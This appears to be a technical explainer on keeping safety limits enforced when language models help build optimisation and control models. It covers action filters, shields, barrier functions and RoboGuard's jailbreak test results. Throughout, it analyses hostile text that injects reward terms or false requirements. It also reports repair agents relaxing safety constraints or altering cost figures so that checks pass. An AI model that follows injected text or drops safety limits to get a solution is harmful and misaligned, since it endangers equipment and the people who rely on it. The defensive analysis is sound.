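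Their formula is for models with whole-number data. Let Δ be the largest absolute determinant of any square block of the constraint matrix, and let C be the largest sum of absolute coefficients in any one objective. If

N ≥ 3·Δ·C

then multiplying the last objective by 1, the one above it by N, the next by N², and so on gives exactly the solutions of the priority order. If the variables themselves must be whole numbers, the required N is larger by a factor equal to the number of variables.

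For the transformer with continuous load, Δ is 1 and C is c, so N must be at least 3c. That is 120 at the ordinary price and 1,920 after the injection, so w = 500 is no longer enough. The formula gives a larger weight than necessary, since any weight above c would work here, but the same N works for every right-hand side. The engineers have to recalculate N when the extracted coefficient changes, but not when the required load rises from 0 to 120 MW.

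Adding priority levels requires much larger weights. If extracted requirements form a middle priority level, the excess has a weight of N², which is about 3.7 million at c = 640. This is above the 10⁶ maximum that Gurobi recommends.

Smaller weights often work in practice. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) used powers of 2 as weights, which reproduced the priority order in every test case solved within the time limit. This is little evidence of how such weights would perform with coefficients an attacker might choose later.

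Outside linear models, a suitable weight may not exist. If the first objective is the squared excess, the priority order still gives 100 MW on an ordinary day, because the same loads have an excess of zero. But the weighted sum gives slightly more than 100 MW at any finite weight, as with the quadratic penalty.

### Priorities in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms for several reward signals ranked by priority. One family of these algorithms estimates each action's future reward under every signal. It keeps the actions whose estimate under the first signal is within a tolerance τ of the best, then narrows those down using the second signal, and so on.

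They prove that the method converges to the right priority order if, among other conditions, the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and τ is smaller than any difference between two actions' true values. Designers generally can't know that difference in advance. For any τ, the eventual loss in the first reward is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each step into the future. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 1. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the second reward, so inflating that reward can't increase the permitted loss.

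In the experiments, the algorithms ranked a safety cost above performance. In a grid world with unsafe squares, one of them was the safest algorithm tested but never earned any reward. In a simulated road junction, every algorithm collided about as often as an agent acting at random, yet improved at reaching its destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, but for a safety limit it is closer to the opposite, because an agent that hasn't learned the first objective goes on to pursue the second. The algorithms also don't guarantee safety during training.

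Unlike a fixed constraint, these methods don't require designers to know beforehand what level of safety is attainable. The priority order for the transformer has the same advantage, since step 1 finds the smallest excess. In an optimisation model, however, the solver can often prove that it has found the minimum, and software can refuse to continue without that proof.

### What a priority order costs

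Each priority level needs its own solve, which matters for a robot that plans several times a second. Later solves can also be harder. A reply in the Gurobi forum thread *Questions on the mechanism of the hierarchical method for multi-objective optimization* explains that the feasible set shrinks with each level and that numerical difficulties may increase.

Gurobi's built-in priority ordering accepts only linear objectives, so it would reject both the squared distance that GPT-4 wrote for the robot arm and the injected term 2x². Engineers can avoid this restriction by solving for each objective separately, but that would also let an attacker inject nonlinear terms.

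A lower-priority objective can only decide among solutions that tie on every higher-priority one. Measuring the excess over 100 MW leaves a wide choice on an ordinary day, because every load from 0 to 100 MW has an excess of zero. If the engineers minimised the load itself, only 0 MW would be left, and the price would never affect the choice.

With a strict priority order, the solver will also accept any loss on a lower-priority objective to avoid even a small violation of a higher-priority one. Suppose that in the emergency a diesel generator could supply the missing 20 MW at 3,000 per megawatt-hour. The solver would spend 60,000 an hour to keep the transformer at 100 MW, as it would under a hard constraint. With a penalty of w = 500, it would overload the transformer instead. A penalty term suits an operator who prefers the overload at that price, because it weighs violations of the rating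 against other costs.

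## How does filtering the available actions protect a limit?

An action filter applies the limit to whatever the planner proposes, regardless of the objective that produced the proposal. In the transformer example, the planner proposes 150 MW both at the ordinary price and with the injected bonus, and the filter cuts the load to 100 MW each time. The filter's output is at most 100 MW for every input, just as every point in a feasible set satisfies the limit whatever the objective.

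A filter can also protect a limit when the language model writes the whole program, including the constraints, because hostile text can't change a filter that runs in separate code under the engineers' control. This works only if every command from the planner to the equipment passes through the filter.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* recommends this arrangement for control systems. The language model adjusts goals and settings every few seconds or minutes, and its outputs pass through a safety filter before they take effect. A fast conventional controller runs the equipment. The survey's stability analysis treats the model's errors as disturbances that are rarely large. That assumption wouldn't hold for errors caused by an attacker's text, but a filter with a fixed allowed set doesn't depend on it.

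### Removing forbidden actions before the choice

An action mask removes the forbidden options before the planner chooses. Suppose the planner can set a load from 0 to 150 MW in steps of 10, which gives it 16 options. The mask removes the five above the 100 MW limit, and the planner chooses from the other eleven, picking 100 MW if the price is positive.

Many planners in this field are agents trained by reinforcement learning, which assign a probability to each action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes how a mask works for these agents. The software sets the probability of every action it can't verify as safe to zero, then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. If an agent gave 150 MW a probability of 0.7, 100 MW 0.2 and 90 MW 0.1, and only 150 MW couldn't be verified as safe, the mask would change these to 0, 2/3 and 1/3.

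A shield enforces rules about sequences of actions as well as single ones. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield in advance from a simplified model of the environment and a rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. One of their example rules is that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before each choice or correct an unsafe choice afterwards. Either way, the guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent reached its decision.

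### When an allowed action leads to a dead end

A filter that checks each action against only the current limit can leave no allowed action later. Suppose maintenance on the cooling system will lower the transformer's limit from 100 to 60 MW at noon, and the load can fall by at most 15 MW from one hour to the next. The filter allows 100 MW at 11:00. At noon the lowest reachable load is 85 MW, so every available action exceeds the new limit.

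The engineers can avoid this by working backwards. To reach 60 MW at noon, the load must be at most 75 MW at 11:00 and at most 90 MW at 10:00. At 9:00 the calculation gives 105 MW, so the ordinary limit of 100 MW applies. If the filter enforces these lower ceilings, the load can always come down in time.

Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, so the shield must keep it out of every state from which it could no longer stop in time. They compute those states by treating the problem as a game against an environment that makes the worst possible moves.

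The states that remain form a control-invariant set, meaning that from every state in the set, some action keeps the system inside it. Krasowski and colleagues build this into their definition by counting an action as safe only if every state it might lead to respects the limits and has at least one safe action. If the system starts in a state with a safe action and the filter permits only safe actions, the system will always have another safe action available.

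For a system with many possible states, software can find such a set by elimination. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, use the following procedure:

1. Divide the possible states into a finite number of regions, and keep the regions that lie entirely within the safety limits.
2. Delete any region in which every action might lead outside the regions still kept.
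3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to delete.

In each remaining region, the shield allows only the actions that can't lead out of the remaining regions. Brorholt and colleagues illustrate the method with a bouncing ball that a player must keep in motion but can hit only when it is at least 4 metres up. They first tried penalties of 1 for each hit and 1,000 for letting the ball stop, but the agent still learned an unsafe strategy.

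Limited braking force also shrinks the set of safe states. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) study a cruise control that must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front, or about 40 metres at 22 metres per second. If the car in front is travelling at 10 metres per second and might brake at any moment, and neither car can brake harder than a quarter of gravitational acceleration, their formula requires a gap of about 82 metres. In their simulations, the controlled car began braking earlier once the filter accounted for the car's limited braking force.

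### Replacing an action with the nearest allowed one

A safety filter can let the planner propose any action and then find the closest allowed one, instead of removing options in advance. Many such filters use a control barrier function, which measures how far the system is from the edge of a safe set. The function is positive inside the set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter limits how quickly the function's value may fall.

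Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, give a version for systems that act in steps. If B is the barrier function, each action must satisfy

B(next state) ≥ α · B(current state)

where α is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If B starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. B counts as a barrier function only if some action satisfies this condition in every state.

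For the transformer with its ordinary limit, B can be the unused room, 100 − x. If x is the current load, p the load the planner proposes and x′ the load the filter sends to the equipment, the filter solves

minimise (x′ − p)², subject to 100 − x′ ≥ α·(100 − x)

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation model with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The engineers write both the objective and the constraint, and an attacker can influence only p. If the current load is 60 MW, the planner proposes 150 MW and α is 0.5, the filter allows 80 MW. If the planner keeps proposing 150 MW, the load then rises to 90 and 95 MW, approaching 100 MW without passing it. With α = 0, the filter allows 100 MW at once, like the simple version, which takes the smaller of p and 100.

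The choice of α affects how well the planner performs. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) note that filters based on invariant sets typically intervene only at the edge of the set. They convert such a set into a barrier function with one adjustable parameter, so that engineers can choose how early the filter intervenes.

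Nakamura and colleagues tested early, gradual intervention on a robot arm that had to pick up an open bag without spilling its contents. A filter that switched abruptly to a backup controller prevented spills but stopped the arm from lifting the bag. With their smoother filter, the share of attempts that were both safe and successful rose from 38% to 80%. Both filters rely on neural networks trained on camera images, so neither has a formal guarantee.

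Ames and colleagues' cruise control uses a single quadratic program, with the desired speed as a penalty term and the safe distance as a hard constraint. When the two conflict, the controller keeps the safe distance and lets the car fall below the desired speed.

The quadratic program must have a solution every time it runs. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, point out that it may have none if the safety condition requires more than the actuators can deliver. For systems with linear dynamics, they derive linear programs that certify in advance that a solution exists throughout a region.

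A predictive safety filter predicts states several steps ahead. Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, describe it as solving a small planning problem to change the proposed action as little as possible while keeping the predicted states safe. In the version that Krasowski and colleagues present, the predicted path must also end in an invariant set. If the filter can't find such a path at some step, it follows the rest of the last path it found, which still ends in that set.

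A simpler design replaces any unsafe action with a fixed fallback or a random safe action, instead of searching for the nearest safe one. Krasowski and colleagues compared this replacement method with masking and nearest-action filtering on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone, using five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. All three methods prevented every violation, whereas the unfiltered agents still broke the limits after training. On the drone task, replacement earned the highest average reward.

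With the nearest-action method, small numerical errors sometimes left the filter's optimisation problem without a solution. The nearest safe action also usually lies on the edge of the safe set, where fewer safe actions remain at the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row could leave the agent with very little choice. Krasowski and colleagues therefore don't recommend the method unless the engineers already have a barrier function or a predictive controller.

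### Checking a whole plan against a formal rule

Some safety rules depend on what is nearby, and a designer can't reduce them to a number like 100 MW in advance. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, present RoboGuard, which checks the plans that a language model writes for a mobile robot. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, a designer supplies safety rules in plain language and a list of the robot's commands. The main experiments used three rules, which were to respect privacy, to harm no one and to avoid hazardous areas.
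2. During operation, a second language model reads the rules, the commands and the robot's current map, which lists regions and objects as text. It never sees the user's request. It reasons through each rule in writing and translates it into temporal logic. If a person is standing in region 1, for example, it might write that the robot must never go there.
3. Ordinary software combines these formulas and converts them into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads the plan one action at a time.
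4. If the automaton finishes in an accepting state, the robot receives the plan. Otherwise, the software discards the plan and returns the safe specification in its place.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposed. The proof covers only the last two steps, so it doesn't show that the second language model wrote the right formulas.

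The tests covered seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit, entering a forbidden area and driving into a person. Each had ten wordings, which gave 70 prompts. The researchers ran every prompt in three kinds of simulated environment with randomised contents, for 210 trials per attack. The planner and RoboGuard's second model both used GPT-4o. The table shows how often the robot would have carried out an unsafe plan.

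| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request in a fixed misleading template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automated rewording | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Automated rewording, with RoboGuard's decisions visible | not tested | 2.5% |
| The same, with the map also visible | not tested | 2.9% |
| The same, with the formulas visible instead of the map | not tested | 3.8% |
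| The same, with both visible | not tested | 5.2% |

The planner completed every harmless task with and without RoboGuard. Even the best-informed attacker succeeded only about one time in twenty, but each automated attack ran for just five rounds, and an attacker who ran more might succeed more often.

Tests on a real wheeled robot gave a similar result. The automated attack succeeded with all 35 harmful prompts when the robot had no protection and with none when RoboGuard was running. In one of these runs, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the robot found a person, RoboGuard wrote a new formula that stopped the robot from driving at them.

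In a separate test limited to office-building environments, written reasoning cut the rate at which unsafe plans got through from 12.8% to 4.3%. When the researchers raised the model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, the rate stayed at 4.3% with reasoning but rose to 25.7% without it.

Ravichandran and colleagues trace the remaining failures to missing or wrong formulas, not to enforcement. Some rules involved complicated timing, and others required the model to recognise, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon. The transformer's limit needs no such interpretation, so engineers can remove this source of error by writing x ≤ 100 themselves.

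RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map, as its designers acknowledge. The second language model, which writes the safety formulas, is kept away from the user's request, but this protects the model only if an attacker can't write to the map either. If the robot copied text from signs or labels into its map, hostile instructions could reach that model.

### What a filter costs

Unlike a fixed cap on the transformer's load, a filter that has to avoid dead ends needs a model of how the system behaves over time. Krasowski and colleagues say the model can be simpler than the real system, as long as it covers everything the real system might do. The filter also needs measurements whose errors stay within known bounds.

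Exact methods become impractical for larger systems because the computation can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Krasowski and colleagues cite a limit of about four variables for one widely used method. Brorholt and colleagues keep the computation manageable by testing sample points in each region, but this provides strong statistical evidence that their shield is safe rather than a proof.

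Uncertainty about the model makes a filter more conservative. In the maintenance example, suppose the engineers can rely on the load falling by only 10 MW an hour instead of 15. The ceiling drops from 100 to 90 MW at 9:00, from 90 to 80 MW at 10:00 and from 75 to 70 MW at 11:00. Over those three hours the transformer carries 25 megawatt-hours less, worth 1,000 at the true price.

Simplified calculations also make a filter more cautious. Ames and colleagues give a simpler formula for the following distance, which requires about 118 metres instead of 82 in the situation above. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an agent behind an overly cautious filter may do nothing useful, like a car that stays parked at the roadside.

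Filtering can also give a worse result when the planner doesn't know what the filter will change. Suppose customers need 150 MW, and a second line can supply up to 50 MW at a profit of 35 per megawatt. A solver with the constraint x ≤ 100 would send 100 MW through the transformer and 50 MW through the second line, earning 5,750 an hour. A planner without that constraint sends all 150 MW through the transformer because it earns 40 per megawatt there. The filter cuts the load to 100 MW, the second line stays empty, and the operator earns 4,000 an hour while customers are 50 MW short.

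In moving systems, the planner and the filter can also conflict indefinitely. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how these filters can make a system come to rest at unwanted points or cycle endlessly. For example, if a robot's goal lies directly behind an obstacle, the planner may keep proposing to drive forward while the filter keeps substituting the nearest safe action, which is to stand still.

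Learning agents can adapt to a filter if they train with it. Brorholt and colleagues found that agents trained with a filter performed better than agents given one only after training. In Krasowski and colleagues' drone experiments, subtracting a small amount of reward whenever the filter intervened made interventions rarer and improved performance.

A solver needs no training, because engineers can give it the same limit as a hard constraint and keep the filter as a backup. The solver then normally plans around the limit, and the filter still holds the load at 100 MW if hostile text removes the constraint. The filter should almost never act, so if it cuts the load by more than a rounding error, something in the model has probably changed.

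## What happens when the hard limits leave no solution?

When hard constraints conflict, the solver reports that the model is infeasible and returns no schedule. This is the main drawback of hard constraints, and it tends to arise at bad moments, because equipment failures and unusual demand cause the conflicts. The transformer still needs an instruction for the next hour, so a person or a program has to decide which constraint to give up.

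### Finding the constraints that conflict

Suppose the transformer and a second line together supply a district. With x for the transformer's load and v for the line's, the model contains four constraints:

- x ≤ 100, the transformer's limit
- v ≤ 50, the line's limit
- x + v ≥ 170, the district's demand
- x ≥ 30, the hospital's supply

The two routes can carry at most 150 MW, so no solution exists. The hospital's requirement does not contribute to the conflict. The other three constraints form an irreducible infeasible subset, which *OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) defines as a set of constraints that has no solution but would have one if any constraint were removed.

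Commercial solvers can find such a set automatically. One method, the deletion filter, leaves out one constraint at a time and solves again:

1. Without the hospital's requirement, there is still no solution, so the filter discards that requirement.
2. Without x ≤ 100, loads of 120 and 50 MW meet the demand, so the filter puts the constraint back.
3. Without v ≤ 50, loads of 100 and 70 MW meet the demand, so the filter puts this one back too.
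4. Without the demand, almost any loads will do, so the demand also goes back.

The three that remain are a smallest conflicting set in the sense that removing any one of them would end the conflict between them. A large model can contain several such sets, and resolving one conflict may reveal another.

The set of conflicting constraints shows where the conflict is, but not which constraint is wrong. *OptiRepair* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a supply chain in which stock and capacity constraints conflict. The cause could be understated capacity, overstated demand or a wrong delivery time, and each needs a different correction. Mathematically, dropping any one constraint in the set resolves that conflict, so removing the transformer's limit works as well as correcting a false demand figure.

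### Why predictive controllers soften some limits

A predictive controller must give the equipment an instruction at every step, so it can't wait for someone to resolve a conflict between constraints, as a day-ahead planner can. An unexpected disturbance may push the system into a state from which no plan satisfies all the constraints. Practical controllers therefore need a separate mechanism for handling infeasibility, as Köhler and Zeilinger (2022) note in *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances*.

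Suppose a controller must keep the transformer's hottest spot at or below 110 °C, and the temperature follows a simple rule:

next temperature = 0.8 × current temperature + 0.2 × load

A cooling failure pushes the temperature to 140 °C. Even with no load, the temperature will be 112 °C at the next step, so a hard limit of 110 °C leaves no solution. The controller still has to choose a load, and 0 MW is clearly better than 100 MW.

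Zeilinger, Morari and Jones (2014), in *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees*, describe the usual compromise. Limits on the inputs, which the controller sets directly, stay hard. Limits on the state, which the controller can only influence, become soft, unless they are critical to safe operation. In the example, the load is the input and must stay between 0 and 100 MW. The temperature is the state, and its limit becomes

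next temperature ≤ 110 + s, with s ≥ 0

The objective penalises the slack variable s, which measures the violation. A controller can choose a load within its range whatever the disturbance has done, so the input limit alone never leaves it without a solution. Instead of using slack, designers could drop the state limits for part of the planning period, but Zeilinger and colleagues warn that this can lead to large violations that designers cannot tune.

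Softening the temperature limit again allows a large enough reward to outweigh the penalty. At 500 per degree, each megawatt adds 0.2 degrees and incurs a penalty of 100, more than the 40 it earns. The controller therefore cuts the load to zero, and one step later it can return to 100 MW. With the injected bonus, a megawatt earns 640, so the controller stays at 100 MW and the next temperature is 132 °C instead of 112 °C. The hard limit on the load still holds. To avoid the extra 20 degrees, the controller could use a strict priority order, minimising the violation first and only then considering the extracted objective.

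Softening can also remove the controller's stability guarantee, which is a proof that the system settles down after a disturbance. The usual proof requires each plan to end in a set of states from which a simple control law can keep the system within every limit from then on. After a large disturbance, there may be no plan that reaches that set in time. Zeilinger and colleagues explain that softening this end condition completely would remove the guarantee. They instead enlarge the set by requiring only the input limits to hold inside it.

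Köhler and Zeilinger keep the limits hard within the plan but relax its starting point. Their controller plans from a nearby state that has a valid plan, and penalises the distance between that state and the real one. For systems that settle down without control, they prove a form of stability under disturbances of any size and bound the total violation. They accept that the real system may exceed its state limits for a while.

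### What language-model repair agents do

When a language model writes an infeasible optimisation model, many systems ask it to try again. ORPilot, Xie's modelling tool, treats infeasibility like a coding error. The language model keeps rewriting the code until the solver returns an optimal solution or the attempts run out. Xie reports that one or two retries fix most failures. In the three large case studies, the generated code ran without errors, so they don't show how the tool handles a real conflict. If the requirements themselves contradict each other, the language model could use a retry to change or drop one of them.

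OR-LLM-Agent (Zhang and Luo, 2025) also repairs its code in a sandbox. *COOPA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on another modelling agent, reports that OR-LLM-Agent allows a limited number of retries and accepts the first result from code that runs and returns an answer. A rewrite that left out the transformer's limit would pass that test.

OptiRepair gives its agent more precise tools. Ao and colleagues took valid supply-chain models and used software to add one of ten kinds of modelling error to each. The agent receives the broken model, a plain-language description of the intended one, and the conflicting set. It can drop or relax constraints by name and change bounds, right-hand sides and objective coefficients. It has 20 steps to get the solver to report an optimal solution. Software then applies up to five checks from inventory theory, such as whether orders swing too sharply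 between periods. If the plan fails, the agent gets up to three rounds to correct it.

A repair counts as successful if it passes both stages. On 284 test problems, a small model trained for the task succeeded 81.7% of the time. The best general-purpose models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 42.2%, and the average over 22 models was 21.3%. Newer models may well score higher, but that wouldn't mean a safety limit is more secure, because the score doesn't measure whether the agent left particular constraints alone.

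Ao and colleagues don't describe a list of protected constraints. During training, the agent loses reward if it changes a constraint outside the conflicting set. A safety limit that conflicts with a false requirement is inside that set, so this penalty doesn't protect it. The five checks don't protect it either, because none compares a capacity in the repaired model with its original value.

In one exchange that Ao and colleagues reproduce, a capacity of 20 units conflicts with an average demand of 45. The agent decides the capacity is wrong and relaxes it, and the solver finds a solution. The agent is right, because the software had lowered the capacity to create the conflict. But inflated demand would produce a similar conflict, and the same repair would then let the plan exceed a real physical limit. Inflated demand was one of the ten error types, and GPT-5.2 repaired it in 2 of 27 cases,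 Gemini 2.5 Pro in none, and the trained model in 23. The failures may include runs that never reached a solution, so they don't show how often an agent relaxed a correct capacity.

Later in the exchange, the plan fails a check because the retailer holds too much stock. The agent guesses that the retailer's storage cost in the objective was distorted and cuts it from $8 to $3. The plan then passes. A storage cost is a fact about the business, and nothing in the exchange confirms the guess.

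OptiChat starts from a model that an expert has written, and answers a user's questions about it. Chen and colleagues consider two ways to restore feasibility. The software can remove constraints from the conflicting set until a solution appears, or it can add slack to selected numbers and minimise the total change. They prefer slack, because each constraint describes something important and users often can't do without it. In the district example, slack on all three conflicting constraints gives

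x ≤ 100 + s₁, v ≤ 50 + s₂, x + v ≥ 170 − s₃

The smallest possible total is 20, and every way of dividing it between the three slack variables is equally good, so the solver may overload the transformer by 20 MW or leave 20 MW of demand unmet. If the model contains only s₃, both limits hold and the district is 20 MW short.

In OptiChat, the user decides which numbers may change, for instance by asking how far production capacities would have to rise. OptiChat then reports the smallest change that makes a solution possible. It warns users who want to change a coefficient that multiplies a variable, because such coefficients often describe fixed properties, like the time a machine needs for a task. It would not warn them about changing the transformer's limit, because that number stands alone on the right-hand side of the constraint.

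Chen and colleagues tested OptiChat with 172 questions about 24 optimisation models. For questions about infeasibility, an answer counted as correct if the language model called the right function with the right arguments. GPT-4.1 and o3 each scored 89.7%. When they had to write their own code instead of using ready-made functions, GPT-4.1 scored 0% and o3 33.3%. In some errors, the language model chose a valid name that didn't match what the user meant. In a repair, that could mean loosening an equipment limit instead of a demand figure.

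### Letting a language model rank the constraints

Other systems use a language model to rate how much each constraint matters. *Learn to Relax with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoCO, in which the model gives every constraint an importance from 0 (negligible) to 1 (critical). The model also proposes a range for each constraint's relaxation factor, where 1 keeps the original limit and a higher value permits some violation. A search then tries different combinations of factors, together with code that uses them.

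The relaxation is temporary. When valid solutions are rare, a search makes faster progress if it can pass through invalid ones. Liu and colleagues measured the gap between the final cost and that of the best known solutions. On average, this gap was 24.7% smaller than with the best earlier methods based on language models. One of the three test problems was a layout task in which facilities had to fit inside safety regions.

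Temporary relaxation does no harm if ordinary code checks the final answer against the original limits. But the importance scores would be a poor guide to what the operator should give up permanently, because they come from text, and an attacker could describe the transformer's limit as a planning guideline. Language models also mistake limits for guidelines without an attacker, as Llama-3-70B did with a cap on price changes.

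*Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets the user choose among compromises. The system, tested on 50 types of infeasible delivery-routing problem, finds these by treating constraint violation as a second objective alongside route cost. A function written by a language model works out what each compromise would require, such as a larger vehicle or a later delivery window. This approach is useful when every constraint is negotiable. But the system measures all violations with a single score, so it treats a safety limit as just as negotiable as a delivery window.

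### What one false requirement can do

Suppose a document says that a contract requires at least 120 MW in every hour, and the language model adds x ≥ 120 to the optimisation model of the transformer, where it conflicts with x ≤ 100. The document's sentence looks like any other requirement and contains no instruction to the language model.

If the software stops when the hard limits leave no solution, an attacker can cause a denial of service with one line of text, and can repeat it every day until someone finds that line.

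If a repair agent takes over, it has to change one of the two constraints. It compares them with a description of the problem that includes the attacker's sentence, so the evidence favours changing the transformer limit, which is the wrong one. If the agent relaxes the limit just enough, the transformer carries 120 MW. If it removes the limit, the solver raises the flow to 150 MW, more than the false contract requires, at the ordinary price of 40.

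When an agent can remove constraints to make a problem solvable, a hard constraint can be weaker than a penalty, because the agent may remove it whatever the extracted price is, while a penalty fails only if that price is high enough. The tests of OptiRepair and OptiChat used modelling errors and altered parameters rather than hostile text, so they don't measure how often hostile text would lead an agent to remove a constraint.

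### Relaxing only what the learned part added

*Learning-Enhanced Reduce—Repair—Refine—Optimize Framework for Real-Time Train Platforming* (Haque, Sehmisch and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to repair infeasible models without changing the original constraints. The software reschedules trains at a German station after a switch fails or a platform closes. The station has eight platform tracks and about 45 trains an hour at its busiest, and the new plan has to be ready within three minutes.

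The full optimisation model is often too slow to reschedule trains after a disruption. Conventional classifiers, trained on solved examples, predict which routes the disruption won't affect, and the software fixes the trains on those routes to their timetabled paths so that the solver has fewer choices to search. The original model's constraints that keep trains apart still apply.

Wrong predictions can leave the reduced model without a solution, which happened in 77 of 226 test cases. The repair step then solves a different problem:

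minimise the number of fixings released, subject to all the original constraints

A fixing is a routing decision that the software fixes in advance. The repair released an average of 2.9 fixings, and the solver then returned to the normal objective with the rest still in place. If the repair fails, the software releases every fixing and solves the original model in the time that remains. The whole method found a valid plan within three minutes in all 226 cases.

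Haque and colleagues also tried a repair based on smallest conflicting sets. It used the solver to find one conflict, released fixings from that conflict, and repeated this until a solution existed. It released about 20 fixings on average, because each round considered only one conflict, and it spent about 90% of its time finding the conflicts. CPLEX's built-in repair tool, FeasOpt, released as few fixings as the main method when the researchers allowed it to relax only the fixings. Engineers can therefore enforce a list of relaxable constraints with an ordinary commercial solver.

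Bad predictions don't make the plan unsafe, because fixing variables only narrows the choice of plans, and any plan that satisfies the reduced model also satisfies the original one. They can still produce a worse plan. When each had three minutes, the method beat the full model in 56.7% of cases but did worse in 16.9%.

The same rule works for constraints from text. Ordinary code marks each constraint as trusted or extracted when it enters the model, and the repair step may release only extracted ones. When the false requirement x ≥ 120 conflicts with the trusted x ≤ 100, the repair step can release only the false requirement, and the solver returns 100 MW. If the trusted constraints have a solution by themselves, releasing all the extracted ones always restores feasibility, so a contradictory requirement can't prevent the solver from producing a schedule either.

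The mark should depend on which code added the constraint, not on the language model's report. In COOPA, the language model attaches a quotation from the source text to every constraint, which would help a reviewer trace x ≥ 120 to a particular document. But a quotation doesn't prove that the mathematics is right. In an example that Li and colleagues give for COOPA, the objective is attached to an accurate quotation of a request to maximise an assembly line's overall capacity, but it adds up all the stations' speeds instead of using the slowest.

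Minimising the number of releases can also fail when an attacker writes some of the constraints. Suppose a genuine contract requires x ≥ 60, and the attacker adds x ≤ 10, x ≤ 11 and x ≤ 12. The software can resolve the conflict by releasing either the one genuine constraint or the three false ones, so it releases the genuine one. Requirements that people depend on, such as the hospital's 30 MW, therefore belong among the trusted constraints.

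### Fallback actions and referral to a person

Sometimes the trusted constraints conflict with one another, and releasing extracted ones doesn't help. Engineers can make this rarer by including safe concessions in the trusted model, such as cancelling a train in the railway model or leaving some demand unmet in a power model. Where a small violation does little harm, ranking the constraints in strict priority order will also produce a schedule. In the remaining cases, the software needs a stored fallback action that it can send to the equipment without running the solver.

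For the transformer, the fallback could be the rest of the last accepted schedule, or a fixed load of 60 MW. Ordinary code should check the fallback against the current limits before each use, because maintenance may have lowered a limit since the engineers approved the fallback. It must also be tolerable for as long as an attacker can keep triggering it. If the fallback disconnects the transformer, a contradictory sentence that reaches the trusted part of the model could cause a blackout.

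The fallback may have to stay in place for a while, because diagnosis takes time. Chen and colleagues asked optimisation experts to describe infeasible models and find the cause. Even with tools to isolate the conflict, the experts most often reported needing between 23 and 55 minutes, while OptiChat took less than one minute.

A language model can explain the conflict if a solver finds it first. In *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) compute a smallest set of conflicting constraints, convert it into a graph of reasons using fixed templates, and have a language model explain the graph to the user. In their tests on project scheduling and degree planning, these explanations contained more of the relevant reasons and fewer errors than those written without the graph. They warn that without that help, a language model may wrongly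 call an alternative infeasible or refer to "constraints" without identifying them.

The operator's screen should show the conflicting constraints and their sources next to any such explanation, because hostile text could influence the explanation too. In the contract example, it would list x ≤ 100 from the engineers' configuration and x ≥ 120 from a supplier's document. The operator could reject the supplier's requirement immediately, but raising the transformer's limit should require an authorised person to change the configuration.

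## How can one check that a limit is still a constraint in the model that is solved?

Language models sometimes turn a limit into a penalty term, even with no attacker involved. The solver then reports an optimal solution, and the schedule looks right at ordinary prices, so the change is harder to notice than an infeasible model, which stops with an error.

### How often do language models change limits unprompted?

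*OptArgus* lists 83 types of error in generated optimisation models, one of which is "softening a hard constraint". This means rewriting a condition that defines the feasible set as a penalty in the objective. The paper's example is a tank in a chemical plant whose stock must never fall below a safety line. If Iₜ is the stock in period t and S is the safety line, the correct model includes Iₜ ≥ S for every t. The faulty one drops that constraint and minimises

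cost + λ · Σ max(0, S − Iₜ)

If the penalty weight λ is too small, the solver lets the tank level fall below its limit whenever that saves enough money. The paper counts this among the most dangerous errors in industrial settings.

The researchers studied naturally occurring errors by having 13 language models each write 484 optimisation models. Experts labelled all 6,292 outputs and found errors in the variables of 1,126, the constraints of 571 and the objective of 92. In 675 outputs, the code did not match the language model's own mathematics. An output could have more than one kind of error.

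The experts didn't label the exact type of error, so the study did not measure how often softening occurs. The paper's scheme places softening in the objective family, so it would account for at most 92 outputs, or about 1.5%, though the experts may have recorded some cases as missing constraints. The researchers left out stronger models such as GPT-5.4 because they made too few errors on these fairly easy problems. Today's best models probably soften limits less often than the ones tested, but nobody seems to have published a rate for them.

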